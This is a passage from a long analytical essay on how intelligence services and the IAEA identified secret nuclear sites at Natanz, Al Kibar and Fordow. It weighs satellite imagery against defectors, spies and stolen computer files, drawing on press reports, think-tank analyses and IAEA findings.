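Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel*, published a different account of the discovery on 23 December 2002. Western officials told him that analysts at American intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been growing more suspicious of Natanz and Arak for about a year. The analysts relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance imagery, supported by procurement data. About six months before the article, American officials gave the IAEA some of their findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites. The agency then assigned a few people in Vienna to study commercial satellite photographs.

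Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that the exiles had only passed on second-hand information. In his account, the United States already knew that Iran had a secret centrifuge programme, watched it dig two enormous holes near Natanz, and told the IAEA the best time to buy incriminating pictures. He wrote that somebody leaked the information at about the same time to the exiles, who got the details wrong. Lewis restated the case a year later in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), after the group again claimed credit.

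The evidence for the briefing is fairly good. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press. When the images came out, he said, "This is not a surprise to us", as recorded in the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). In *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) put the briefing nearly three months before the press conference. That would date the briefing to May, while Hibbs's figure points to June. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, but he and Gerami wrote only that the briefing "reportedly" took place.

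The earlier part of the story, about a year of growing suspicion, is harder to check because it depends on officials whom Hibbs did not name. Later statements support it, but they come from people with reputations to defend. CIA director George Tenet said in February 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to say that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised his agency. He was answering David Kay, who had just told the Senate that American intelligence had been almost completely wrong about Iraq's weapons. Kay accused Tenet of deflecting criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. President George W. Bush weakened Tenet's case when he told reporters that Iran's programme had come to light because "a dissident group pointed it out to the world".

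American analysts may also have had help from a human source. Lewis cites Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* for the claim that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and the CIA left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Tinner's information could explain why the Americans were looking for a centrifuge plant in Iran. It could have been the first lead to Natanz only if he knew where the plant was, which Lewis does not suggest.

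The Americans and the IAEA could not tell from the site's location alone how far Iran had got. Kerr's *More on NCRI and Iran* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) quotes another part of Hibbs's article, in which IAEA officials expected an enrichment plant at Natanz to take "a number of years at least" to become operable. One official worried that ElBaradei would travel there and find empty buildings. But after the visit, a State Department official told Kerr that inspectors had been "taken aback" by how advanced the plant was. The Americans may not have known this either, or may have chosen not to tell the IAEA.

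### Where the exiles got their information

The group has always credited its own people with its findings. In *Information on Newly-Detected Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime*, published in May 2003, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (2003) attributed them to "highly-placed sources" of the MEK and repeated that it had revealed Natanz and Arak. When John Negroponte, a former American intelligence chief, later told a television interviewer that opponents of the regime inside Iran had revealed the enrichment work, the group issued a press release under his name. Lewis objected that Negroponte had not held that post in 2002 and had made the remark in passing. But in the release the group claimed only that it had "first revealed" the programme, which is true of the public disclosure even if the Americans had known for a year.

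Hassan Rouhani gave the exiles' account some support. In a 2004 speech that Kerr quotes, he said that MEK people had come and gone around Natanz, taken photographs and obtained information from individuals by telephone. He also blamed one or two employees of Iran's atomic agency, who he said had spied for other countries and photographed the digging, and he mentioned satellites. Rouhani had good reason to blame spies rather than admit carelessness, but less reason to credit the MEK with real investigative work, since his government hated the group. However, he did not say which source came first, and Iranian security officials may have been guessing.

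Others say that Israel supplied the information. The journalist Gareth Porter collects the early versions of this claim in *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop* (2008). Very senior Israeli intelligence officials told Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar, who wrote a book on Iran's programme, that Israel had known about Natanz for a full year before the press conference but that they had kept quiet to protect their sources. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of the last Shah, told the *New Yorker* that "a friendly government" had given the details to more than one opposition group. Asked whether he meant Israel, he smiled and explained why such a government would prefer an opposition group to announce the details.

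Hersh reported that ElBaradei had told him much the same, though ElBaradei had heard it from someone else. The most definite version came much later, in ProPublica's *Inside Israel's June 13 attack on Iran* (2025), based on interviews with ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials who asked for anonymity. According to the article, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off a dissident group, which went public two years later.

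Most of these reports may come from the same Israeli service, which gains from appearing to have been first, so they may not be independent. Ahy belonged to a rival faction of the opposition and may have been glad to take credit away from the MEK. The dates also differ by about a year. If the Mossad found Natanz in 2000, when building had just begun, satellite images would have shown little, and an agent or an intercept would be a more likely source. The officials' explanation to Melman and Javedanfar also supports a human source.

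Wayne White, a former State Department intelligence official, doubted that the MEK still had well-placed people in the Iranian bureaucracy. But Israel had had relations with the MEK since the late 1990s and had helped it broadcast into Iran, so it had a way to pass the group a tip.

The announcement gave the director's name, the office address and the story of the governor's quarrel, which satellite pictures could not have supplied. If Lewis is right about an American leak, the exiles must have received much more than images and coordinates or added to them from their own contacts. The vague description of the plant's purpose fits a source who knew the contractors and local officials but had never learned what the halls were for. However, a foreign intelligence service could have collected the same details from agents in Iran and left out the word "centrifuge" to protect those agents. Perhaps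 the most likely explanation is that a tip pointed the exiles to the area and their contacts supplied the local detail, but no published evidence establishes this.

Natanz is therefore a weak example of insiders leading and satellites following, though people often cite it as one. The research institute did get its first lead from the exiles, and images then helped to correct it. But the American government's first lead may have been a picture of two pits, or a shipment that analysts traced to the people building there. Hibbs's officials said only that the case rested "in part" on imagery, so an agent may also have contributed. Natanz is only slight evidence against the weaker claim that imagery seldom establishes a building's purpose without inside help, since both the institute and the American agencies combined the pictures with other information.

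### From the announcement to inspection

Governments had been briefing the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, and the agency had the coordinates of Natanz before the exile group's announcement in August 2002. The publicity made the site much harder for Iran to ignore. Rouhani recalled that the IAEA began asking questions because of the uproar in the Western press. In September Iran officially told the agency about the site and announced a long-term plan to build power stations and the plants to supply them with fuel. In December it still denied any hidden nuclear activity, and it postponed ElBaradei's visit until February 2003.

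When ElBaradei reached Natanz, he found a pilot plant where workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). Iran intended to start testing machines there in June. The large halls next to the pilot plant were to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, with the first due to arrive in early 2005. These findings confirmed what Albright and Hinderstein had inferred from the buildings.

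The inspectors then turned to Iran's earlier work, much of which it had never reported. In September 2003 the IAEA's board demanded a full account. Rouhani said that Iranian leaders feared a trap, because an honest report could get Iran referred to the UN Security Council and an incomplete one would violate the board's resolution. In October he made a deal with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany. Iran would give the account, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend part of its fuel work, and the Europeans would oppose referring Iran to the Security Council.

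While preparing the account, the Iranians found that the IAEA already knew much of what they had thought was secret. China and Russia had reported their dealings with Iran. The agency also had a student's dissertation that described one secret test, and a published paper by a scientist who had worked on another project. The results of environmental sampling also surprised the Iranians. Rouhani said that Iranian officials had welcomed the sampling because they expected it to clear them, and that even their technical staff had not fully realised that the imported centrifuge equipment was contaminated.

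The exiles later announced more sites, with much less success. The IAEA's board took more than two years to formally find that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, although the agency had routinely reported earlier violations by Iraq, Romania and North Korea to the Security Council.

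## Al Kibar, 2007: the reactor in the Syrian desert

Just after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a large square building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. It housed an almost finished reactor that Syria had never reported to the IAEA. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2006 but could not tell what it was for. They found out in the spring of 2007, when Israel showed them photographs of the interior that its agents had copied from a Syrian official's computer. The roles of imagery and inside information are easier to separate here than at Tarmiya or Natanz.

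### Contacts with North Korea

The American government presented its evidence to reporters in April 2008, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*. The officials, who spoke anonymously, said they had been collecting information since 2001 on dealings between senior Syrians and North Koreans from nuclear organisations. They reread older reports and concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria, and North Korea was looking for a reactor component that the Americans believed was meant for that site. By 2003 analysts judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, mainly because of who was involved, but they did not know where the site was.

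The officials did not explain how they had learned this. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) gives a partial explanation, drawn from press reports and books. In the spring of 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between Syria and North Korea, many of them between Pyongyang and a place in the desert called Al Kibar. The agency passed its file to Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart. Israeli intelligence had just learned that it had missed a secret nuclear programme in Libya, and in February 2004 Mossad analysts reported that Syria had one too, though their director, Meir Dagan, was sceptical.

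The American officials gave a later and vaguer account of the location. They said that in 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region, but not its exact location. They may have been keeping quiet about the intercepts, or somebody may have later attached the name Al Kibar to calls that analysts could trace only to a wider area. If the intercepts did include the name, they were the first lead. Otherwise the first lead was a satellite image, found after analysts learned which region to search from a tip of unknown origin. The tip could have come from an agent, so the case is only modest evidence against the claim that insiders supply the first lead.

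The Syrians had tried to keep their own messages secret. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, the presidential adviser who ran the project according to Israeli accounts, had motorcycle couriers carry sensitive papers in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director at Syria's military research centre told an interviewer that staff sent to the reactor learned nothing beyond their own specialities. These precautions did not cover the North Koreans, Syria's foreign partner. Lewis later wondered whether a Syrian review would conclude that the North Koreans had compromised the project's secrecy while giving help that Syria could have found less conspicuously elsewhere.

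### A building without the usual signs

When American analysts searched images of the region in 2005 or 2006, they found a large unidentified building in a remote spot near the river. Its exterior was already complete. The only sharp pictures in their archive showed it in much the same state, so they had missed the stage of construction when the reactor would have been visible from above. The building showed none of the signs that one official said he would have expected: a massive electricity supply, massive ventilation and, most importantly, a cooling system.

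The Syrians designed the reactor building at Al Kibar to look like a plain box from above. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which the Syrian one resembled, stands in a building with a distinctive profile. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) points out that the Yongbyon reactor has a tall stack for venting carbon dioxide and a separate cooling tower. At Al Kibar, the builders first put up a main hall with a similar profile, then surrounded it with thin curtain walls and covered it with a light false roof.

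David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security worked out much of how the site was disguised in a report summarised in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008). The building looked small and shallow, but it evidently stood over chambers tens of metres deep, with room for the reactor, a reserve water tank and pools for spent fuel. Trenches seemed to hide the power lines. An underground system that discharged into the Euphrates took the place of a cooling tower. The building appeared to have slatted openings along its walls instead of a stack, and these were hidden from satellites overhead.

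The setting also helped conceal the building, which stood in a canyon behind an earth mound that blocked the view from the canyon floor. No guards or anti-aircraft missiles were visible nearby. Lewis (2008), in *More Boxology*, passed on a friend's suggestion that the building was meant to look, at first glance, like a ruined Byzantine fortress. According to a book extract in The Jerusalem Post, the cover story was that the site was a farm for agricultural experiments.

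Some experts outside government doubted for months after the bombing that the building had been a reactor. In an article that Middle East Transparent reposted, the Israeli scientist Uzi Even objected that satellite photographs showed no chimney, although construction had been under way for at least four years. He also noted that openings visible in one wall in 2003 were gone by 2007. Albright and Brannan's account of the ventilation explains the missing chimney, and the added curtain walls could explain why the openings disappeared.

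### Vienna or London

The photographs that settled the question came from a computer, but published accounts disagree about where and when Israeli agents broke into it.

In the better-known version, which the journalist David Makovsky told in the *New Yorker* in 2012, the computer belonged to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Othman was in Vienna in early March 2007 for a meeting of the IAEA's board. Mossad agents entered the place where he was staying, copied his computer's contents in under an hour and left no trace. They obtained about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building, according to Ynetnews' *IAF dropped 17 tons of explosives on Syria reactor in '07*. Oleson adds that they installed software on the computer to continue monitoring it.

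In the other version, the theft took place in London. The Jerusalem Post's extract says that in late 2006 Unit 8200 intercepted the hotel booking of a senior Syrian official, whom it does not name, and that agents followed him there and installed a spying program on his laptop. The haul in this version was also larger and included construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. *Der Spiegel* also placed the theft in London. A third book, which Al Majalla summarises, dates the London burglary to July 2007. That date must be wrong for the photographs, since Israel had shown them to the Americans in April.

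The Vienna version fits the other dates better. Dagan took the material to the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on 8 March 2007, within days of the supposed break-in. If the Mossad had held the same pictures since late 2006, it would have waited at least two months to show him evidence of a reactor in a neighbouring country, which is hard to believe. The American officials also said they obtained the photographs in the spring and had "dozens" of them. In an August 2026 interview Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence at the time, said that Israel had known very little in 2006 and got its images through "an operation with a Syrian scientist". This description suits Othman, a physicist, though read loosely it could fit the break-in in either city. Israel may also have broken into two computers, and later writers may have treated the two burglaries as one.

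Either way, the agents took files from a man who did not intend to share them, so the photographs count as stolen records rather than a human source.

### What the photographs showed

The reactor was a type that runs on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant to fuel it. Rods of uranium metal sit in channels through a large block of graphite, which slows the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. Carbon dioxide flows through the channels and carries the heat to heat exchangers, where water removes it. Operators insert fuel and control rods from above, so the floor over the core has a regular pattern of holes.

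One of the photographs showed this floor before workers had poured concrete around the tubes, whose arrangement resembled the one at Yongbyon. Another showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before installation, wrapped in small water pipes to protect the concrete from heat and radiation. A third showed the liner in place inside the half-built vessel. The building also had heavily shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and a pool that looked suitable for spent fuel. It had no equipment for generating electricity, and the officials considered the reactor ill-suited to research, which left plutonium production as the likely purpose. Only North Korea had built a reactor of this kind in the previous 35 years.

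The stolen photographs showed a reactor core but could have been taken anywhere, including North Korea, so American analysts compared them with satellite images of the Syrian building. The windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. The analysts also traced one ventilation duct in the photographs from a crawlspace inside the building, through the wall and out of a window, and found the same duct in the satellite images. These matches established that the photographs showed the Syrian building, and therefore that it was a reactor.

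The computer also held a picture of Othman beside a North Korean man. The Washington Times (2008) identified the North Korean as Chon Chibu, who oversaw the plant that made fuel for Yongbyon. American officials already knew his face because he had taken part in the international talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

President George W. Bush, whose government had gone to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, wanted more checking. CIA analysts examined whether the building could be a power station or a water treatment plant, and whether North Korea was building the reactor for itself to replace the one it had promised to shut down. A separate team assigned to challenge the conclusion gave up, remarking, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor." In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), Lewis and several other outside experts studied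 the released pictures and thought the reactor might have been quite a bit smaller than Yongbyon's, although American officials called the two similar in size. Lewis did not doubt that it was a reactor.

### The Iranian defector

Some accounts partly credit Ali-Reza Asgari, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a former deputy defence minister who disappeared in December 2006 or February 2007. Oleson, relying partly on *Der Spiegel*, writes that he apparently defected to the United States and confirmed that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, with North Korean help and Iranian money. The Americans then passed this on to Israel.

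If this is true, Asgari is the only named human source, but his contribution was probably small because analysts had picked out the building before he disappeared. Oleson does not say that Asgari named the site or described a reactor, so at most he confirmed a general suspicion about Syria. In April 2008 the American officials spoke at length about North Korea and did not present Iran as a partner in the project. They may have been protecting Asgari, or may have doubted what he told them about the money. According to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, whom Al Majalla cites, the two countries' intelligence services disagreed about whether Iran knew what it was paying for.

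The press reported rumours that Asgari had spied for the West for years before he left. If so, he could have been the source of an earlier tip, such as the one in 2005 about Deir ez-Zor, but nobody has published evidence for this.

### Would the cooling pipes have been enough?

Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, argued in September 2008 that the stolen photographs had only sped up the discovery. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes his remarks. He acknowledged that "a report from a foreign partner" had first identified the building as a reactor. But he said that his analysts had already marked it as a suspicious target on imagery, and that in the spring of 2007 the Syrians laid pipes for a massive cooling system down to the Euphrates. After that, he said, "there would have been little doubt", and reports of contacts between Pyongyang and Damascus would have shown who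 was helping.

If Hayden was right, the satellites would have identified the reactor a little later even without inside information. His argument matters because Al Kibar is otherwise a good example of a site that imagery found but only inside information could explain.

The dates partly support him. Israel had the photographs by 8 March 2007 and the Americans saw them in April. The officials at the 2008 briefing said the pipeline and pump house looked complete from the outside in early August. They said the reactor could have started at any time after that, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Analysts working without the photographs might therefore have recognised the reactor up to about five months later than they did, but still before it started operating.

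It is less certain that this would have been soon enough for Israel. Amir Peretz, Israel's defence minister until June 2007, thought Israel would have to reconsider an attack once the reactor was operating. The air strike came six months after Israel obtained the photographs, and the Israelis spent much of that time checking the evidence and arguing with Washington about what to do. If the pipes had convinced analysts only in August, Israel would have had about five weeks before the date it actually attacked. The evidence would also have been weaker, and even with the photographs, the Bush administration did not think it had enough to justify a pre-emptive strike.

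The pipes were also harder to interpret than Hayden suggested. A pipeline from a river into the desert may carry water for crops or for a treatment plant. The American officials ruled out these uses because they saw no pipes leading from the site to fields or a water works, and an oil-fired power station because the site had no turbines or fuel tanks. But SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) argues that a 2004 image already shows the trace of a pipeline to the site from a water treatment plant in the desert. After the bombing, the Syrians began connecting the site's pumps to a treatment plant a few kilometres away, which the Americans took for a cover story.

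Other accounts also put the pipes earlier than Hayden did. The Jerusalem Post's extract describes suspicious-looking pipes running to a pumping station in photographs from 2002. Oleson lists satellite images of a cooling station connected to the building among the evidence that still left analysts unsure, but gives no date for them. The officials' dates are probably more reliable, because the officials had compared the photographs with their own images. But if any of these earlier sightings is correct, analysts could have seen part of the water system for some time without concluding that it cooled a reactor.

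The best evidence for Hayden's view comes from outside government. Albright and Brannan bought a commercial image of a long stretch of the Euphrates, taken on 10 August 2007, and searched it for the site Israel had bombed. In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (2007), they picked out a tall building about 780 metres from the river and suggested that it might house a reactor and that a pump station on the bank might supply its cooling water. They published this in October, six months before the interior photographs became public. However, they were looking for the target of an air raid that press reports had already linked to a nuclear plant, and they wrote only that the building "may" contain a reactor.

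Hayden said that his analysts drew on virtually every form of intelligence, including human sources, and he relied on reports about North Korea to make sense of the pipes. He also had a reason to play down the photographs, since a foreign service had supplied the decisive evidence on a building that his own agency had failed to explain. Lewis wrote that he was "inherently suspicious" of such heroic accounts. The CIA would probably have recognised the reactor eventually without Israel's help, but this would not show that satellite images could have identified it without any inside information.

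### The strike and the rubble

Bush suggested taking the evidence to the IAEA first, then asking the UN Security Council for sanctions. Olmert refused. According to a senior American official quoted in the Jerusalem Post's extract, Olmert predicted that the Syrians would respond by building "a proverbial kindergarten" on top of the reactor to prevent a strike. Israel bombed it before Syria had loaded any fuel, then said nothing publicly, so that President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating. The American officials gave a similar reason for waiting seven months to disclose what they knew. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018.

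The bombs brought down the central hall and the light walls and roof around it. Syrian workers covered the reactor vessel with tarpaulins and removed equipment, often at night. On 10 October they blew up what was left of the building. The demolition exposed the parts too solid to collapse, and satellites photographed them. The thick concrete vessel, the shielded heat-exchanger rooms and what was probably the fuel pool were where the stolen photographs had shown them. With the roof gone, overhead imagery could now confirm the identification. By the end of October the Syrians had buried the remains, and they later put up a new metal-framed building there.

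### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

Syria denied everything and at first refused to let the IAEA in, but it allowed a small team to visit for one day in June 2008. The inspectors found a cleared site, but their samples contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, according to the Jewish Policy Center. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions. The agency replied that their chemical composition did not fit this explanation. In 2009 the agency also reported finding graphite, which Syria denied.

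Othman, the official who publicly defended Syria's position, insisted that Israel had not hit a nuclear facility, rejected the agency's conclusions about the uranium and said there was no graphite.

In May 2011 the IAEA reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It based this conclusion on the photographs, satellite imagery, the layout of the site and the samples. No inspector had seen the reactor, and the agency depended on governments for the photographs that showed it most clearly. The agency's own samples supported the other evidence but could not have identified a reactor by themselves, because processed uranium can come from several kinds of plant. The following month the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the Security Council.

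The report did not establish where Syria had meant to get the reactor's fuel. A reactor of this kind needs tens of tonnes of uranium metal, and nobody outside Syria had publicly accounted for it. The IAEA had been asking since 2008 to visit three other places it thought were "functionally related" to the reactor. In 2011 it said that it could not assess what they were for.

### What inspectors found after Assad

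Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three related places in 2024, a few months before rebels overthrew it. Samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with turning concentrated uranium ore into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The new government said it could not explain the particles, but it agreed to give the agency unrestricted access.

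On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site that was on no public list. Inspectors visited the following month with Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general. According to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and found boxes scattered everywhere. Syria also showed them a large stock of graphite.

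The IAEA sent its findings to member states on 1 September 2026, and Murphy (2026) described them for Reuters in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The agency confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction. It verified about 73 tonnes of natural (unenriched) uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the fuel itself. It said the old government should have declared the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store.

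Diggers at Al Kibar had meanwhile uncovered part of the cooling system, nearly two decades after Hayden's analysts saw workers laying its pipes. The IAEA judged the find consistent with a reactor's cooling system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Grossi told reporters that the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type that was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). On 9 September the board declared that Syria was no longer in breach.

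### Who had known about the related places

Outsiders had known of the three related sites for 18 years, but knew much less about what happened there. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, the IAEA now says that one was for "conversion and/or fuel fabrication activities". The other two stored construction materials, and Syria had also planned to reprocess spent fuel at one of them. That plan may answer a question that puzzled Israeli officials in 2008, when they knew of no Syrian plant that could reprocess the fuel.

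The conversion site is probably Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus. Ynetnews reported that the Institute for Science and International Security had named it years earlier as a plant for turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium tetrafluoride, a compound from which uranium metal can be made. However, according to a January 2013 Carnegie Endowment analysis, information pointed to suitable equipment at Marj as-Sultan, but nobody, as far as its author knew, had clearly identified fuel there. The IAEA most likely learned of all three places from a member government, since its inspectors had not been to them. Whether that government relied on an agent, stolen files or satellite images is not public.

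Estimates of the amount of fuel turned out to be close. Before 2026 the usual figure for the missing uranium was 50 tonnes, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) still described as "alleged". A *Der Spiegel* article reposted by Middle East Transparent cited Western intelligence findings that Syria was keeping about 8,000 fuel rods in a secret underground site, where it had "very likely" also built a new reactor or an enrichment plant. The rods were real, and if there were 8,000 of them they would weigh just under 7 kilograms each. But the IAEA's list of undeclared facilities includes no second reactor and no enrichment plant.

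The fuel store was new to the IAEA, though perhaps not to Israel and the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, a week before Grossi's visit, that both governments had been watching "Site 99", where the old government had stored material from the reactor project. Israel had bombed the site's entrances soon after Assad fell. When the Americans raised the matter, Syria's new leaders said they had not known the site held nuclear material. So foreign intelligence may have prompted Syria's July declaration.

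Site 99 and the declared store may not be the same place. The American official who spoke to Axios described uranium ore concentrate and "leftovers", whereas the IAEA found metal and finished fuel rods. The Alma Center's *The Nuclear Material Remaining in Syria* points to another discrepancy. The officials expected the material to leave the country, but Syria then announced that it would stay. The officials may have been imprecise, or the plan may have changed. They did not say how anyone had learned what was inside. Israel was evidently watching the surroundings closely, because it noticed movements there in the summer of 2026 and suspected the Syrians of trying to reach the material. Such surveillance could not have revealed uranium behind a wall, so Israel had probably learned what was stored there from an earlier source, perhaps a person or a document from the old programme.

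## Fordow, 2009: the enrichment plant inside a mountain

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building a second enrichment plant, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant, which it calls Fordow, four days earlier in a letter that gave almost no detail. Satellites had photographed the tunnel entrances as early as 2004, and American analysts had suspected the site since 2006. They became confident that it was an enrichment plant only in 2009, probably with help from an Iranian official who was spying for Britain.

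### Looking for a second plant

Western agencies expected Iran to build something like Fordow. Inspectors visited Natanz regularly, so Iran could not make bomb material there without them noticing. If it expelled them, everyone would assume it was making bomb material. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an unnamed official said that another secret underground plant was therefore Iran's "obvious option", and that American and allied services had spent several years looking for one. In Iraq, by contrast, analysts had misread Tarmiya because they were not considering calutrons.

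TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, based partly on an interview with the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, dates the first suspicion to 2006, when the CIA noticed unusual activity at the mountain. The Iranians had moved an anti-aircraft battery there, which the article calls a clear sign that they were building something important. It does not attribute the detail about the battery to Panetta or explain how the CIA learned of it. A satellite is the most likely source, since such weapons stand in the open. A senior intelligence official quoted in Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* said that several streams of intelligence had helped, and that the digging was one clear sign from satellites.

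Panetta said that he first heard about the site in January 2009, before he took office. The CIA then spent months seeking better intelligence and "conducting covert operations into that area". He would not describe the operations or explain how the agency had concluded that the site was nuclear. An American counterterrorism official told TIME only that knowledge from "multiple sources" had grown enough to support a "high-confidence conclusion" earlier that year.

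Until then analysts had disagreed. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some thought the site had to be nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to distract the West while Iran worked elsewhere. He said the doubts faded as American and European agencies shared intelligence, including information from Iranian computers they had broken into. Jacquard was not an official, and TIME quotes no government official confirming the break-ins.

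### The spy in Tehran

The New York Times' *The Secret History of the Push to Strike Iran* (2019) reported that a source working for British intelligence had discovered the plant in April 2008. Britain passed "rudimentary details" to the American and Israeli services. The newspaper later named the source as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister whom Iran hanged in January 2023. According to the later article, which The Irish Times republished as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), Western agencies had long known from satellite images that Iran was building something inside the mountain, but had taken it for a military storage site. Yoni Koren, chief of staff to Israel's defence minister in 2008, said the British information "shocked us".

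The case that Akbari was a source on Fordow rests mainly on three Western officials, who said his intelligence was part of what the British shared in 2008. Two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guards, which owns the base where the plant stands, said Iran identified him as the source in 2019 with Russian help. His televised confession adds little, because he said in a recording that his interrogators had coerced it. His family denies that he was a spy, and Britain has never commented. But he had the right connections. He was close to Iran's chief nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and had been a deputy to Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister.

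Similar claims about a British agent had appeared long before Akbari was named. *British agent exposed true purpose of Qom reactor*, Ben-Yishai's December 2009 article for the Israeli news site Ynet, reported that American, British and Israeli satellites had recorded the construction for years, but that the West learned its purpose only from an agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. According to the article, information from another Western agency agreed with the agent's, and Iran declared the plant because it had exposed him. This account does not fit Akbari well, because Iran released him four months after arresting him in 2008, and officials continued to seek his advice for years. Ben-Yishai's informants may have heard a garbled version of that arrest, or Britain may have had more than one agent.

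An official at the White House briefing seemed to contradict this account when he said that "from the very beginning" there had been information that Iran intended the site as a covert centrifuge plant. If he meant 2006, another human source or an intercept may have identified the plant before Akbari did, and may even have supplied the first lead. But the reporter had asked whether the assessment changed before or after President Obama took office, so the official may have meant the beginning of Obama's presidency, nine months after the British tip.

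The later date fits better with what American agencies wrote at the time. Their November 2007 estimate on Iran judged that covert enrichment work had probably not restarted by the middle of that year. Gareth Porter, the journalist who had collected the Israeli claims about Natanz, wrote for Common Dreams (2009) that a source familiar with the full classified text said it contained no evidence of a second enrichment site. The Americans had therefore probably noticed the mountain by 2006 without knowing what was inside it. If so, Fordow contradicts the strong form of the claim about insiders but supports the weak form.

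The contributions of the other services are less clear. The White House officials said the United States, Britain and France had developed the intelligence together, but refused to say which had it first. TIME reported that French intelligence had also been looking for a secret plant, but did not credit it with any particular discovery. Panetta said Israeli intelligence helped prepare the presentation for the IAEA. The New York Times, though, reported that Israel learned of the plant's purpose from Britain.

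The accounts also disagree on when the last doubts disappeared. TIME says that little doubt remained by the spring of 2009, whereas Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* says the three allied agencies corroborated their information that summer. Either way, about a year passed between the British tip and a firm conclusion. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, a paper prepared for the announcement, attributes the change to "an accumulation of evidence" earlier in 2009 but does not describe that evidence.

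### Why the images were not enough

Paul Brannan, who had analysed the Syrian reactor site with David Albright, traced the work at Fordow through commercial images. Images from June 2004 showed two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of excavated earth. Little had changed by March 2005. By January 2009 workers had excavated much more, and by late September they had covered the new excavation and both entrances.

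These pictures showed that someone was enlarging a tunnel and wanted to protect it. The size of the earth heap gave a rough minimum for the space inside, but the pictures could not show whether the tunnel would hold centrifuges, missiles or a command post. With only 3,000 centrifuges, the plant did not need a conspicuous power supply. When inspectors visited in October 2009, they found a building with electrical transformers and water chillers, which might have been a useful clue in overhead images. However, other underground facilities also need power and cooling, and some of Fordow's support buildings had still been under construction in September.

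The number of similar sites made Fordow harder to identify. Brannan's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* (2009) describes its original tunnel as "one of many throughout the country" associated with the military. Porter likewise wrote that American intelligence was constantly watching many tunnel sites, including this one. The purpose of some Iranian tunnels is still unknown.

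Suppose a country has 100 guarded tunnels, and one contains centrifuges. If every enrichment plant has an anti-aircraft battery, but so does one in ten ordinary tunnels, then looking for batteries cuts the list to about 11 sites, ten of them ordinary tunnels. To identify the plant, an analyst would need either several independent signs or one that is almost never found at ordinary tunnels. A well-placed human source can provide the second kind.

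American officials gave this ambiguity as a reason for keeping quiet. When asked why they had not exposed the plant years earlier, one official said that at an early stage such a facility "could have multiple uses". They waited until construction had gone far enough to make its purpose undeniable. They may have had other reasons, such as protecting a spy.

### Finding the mountain after the announcement

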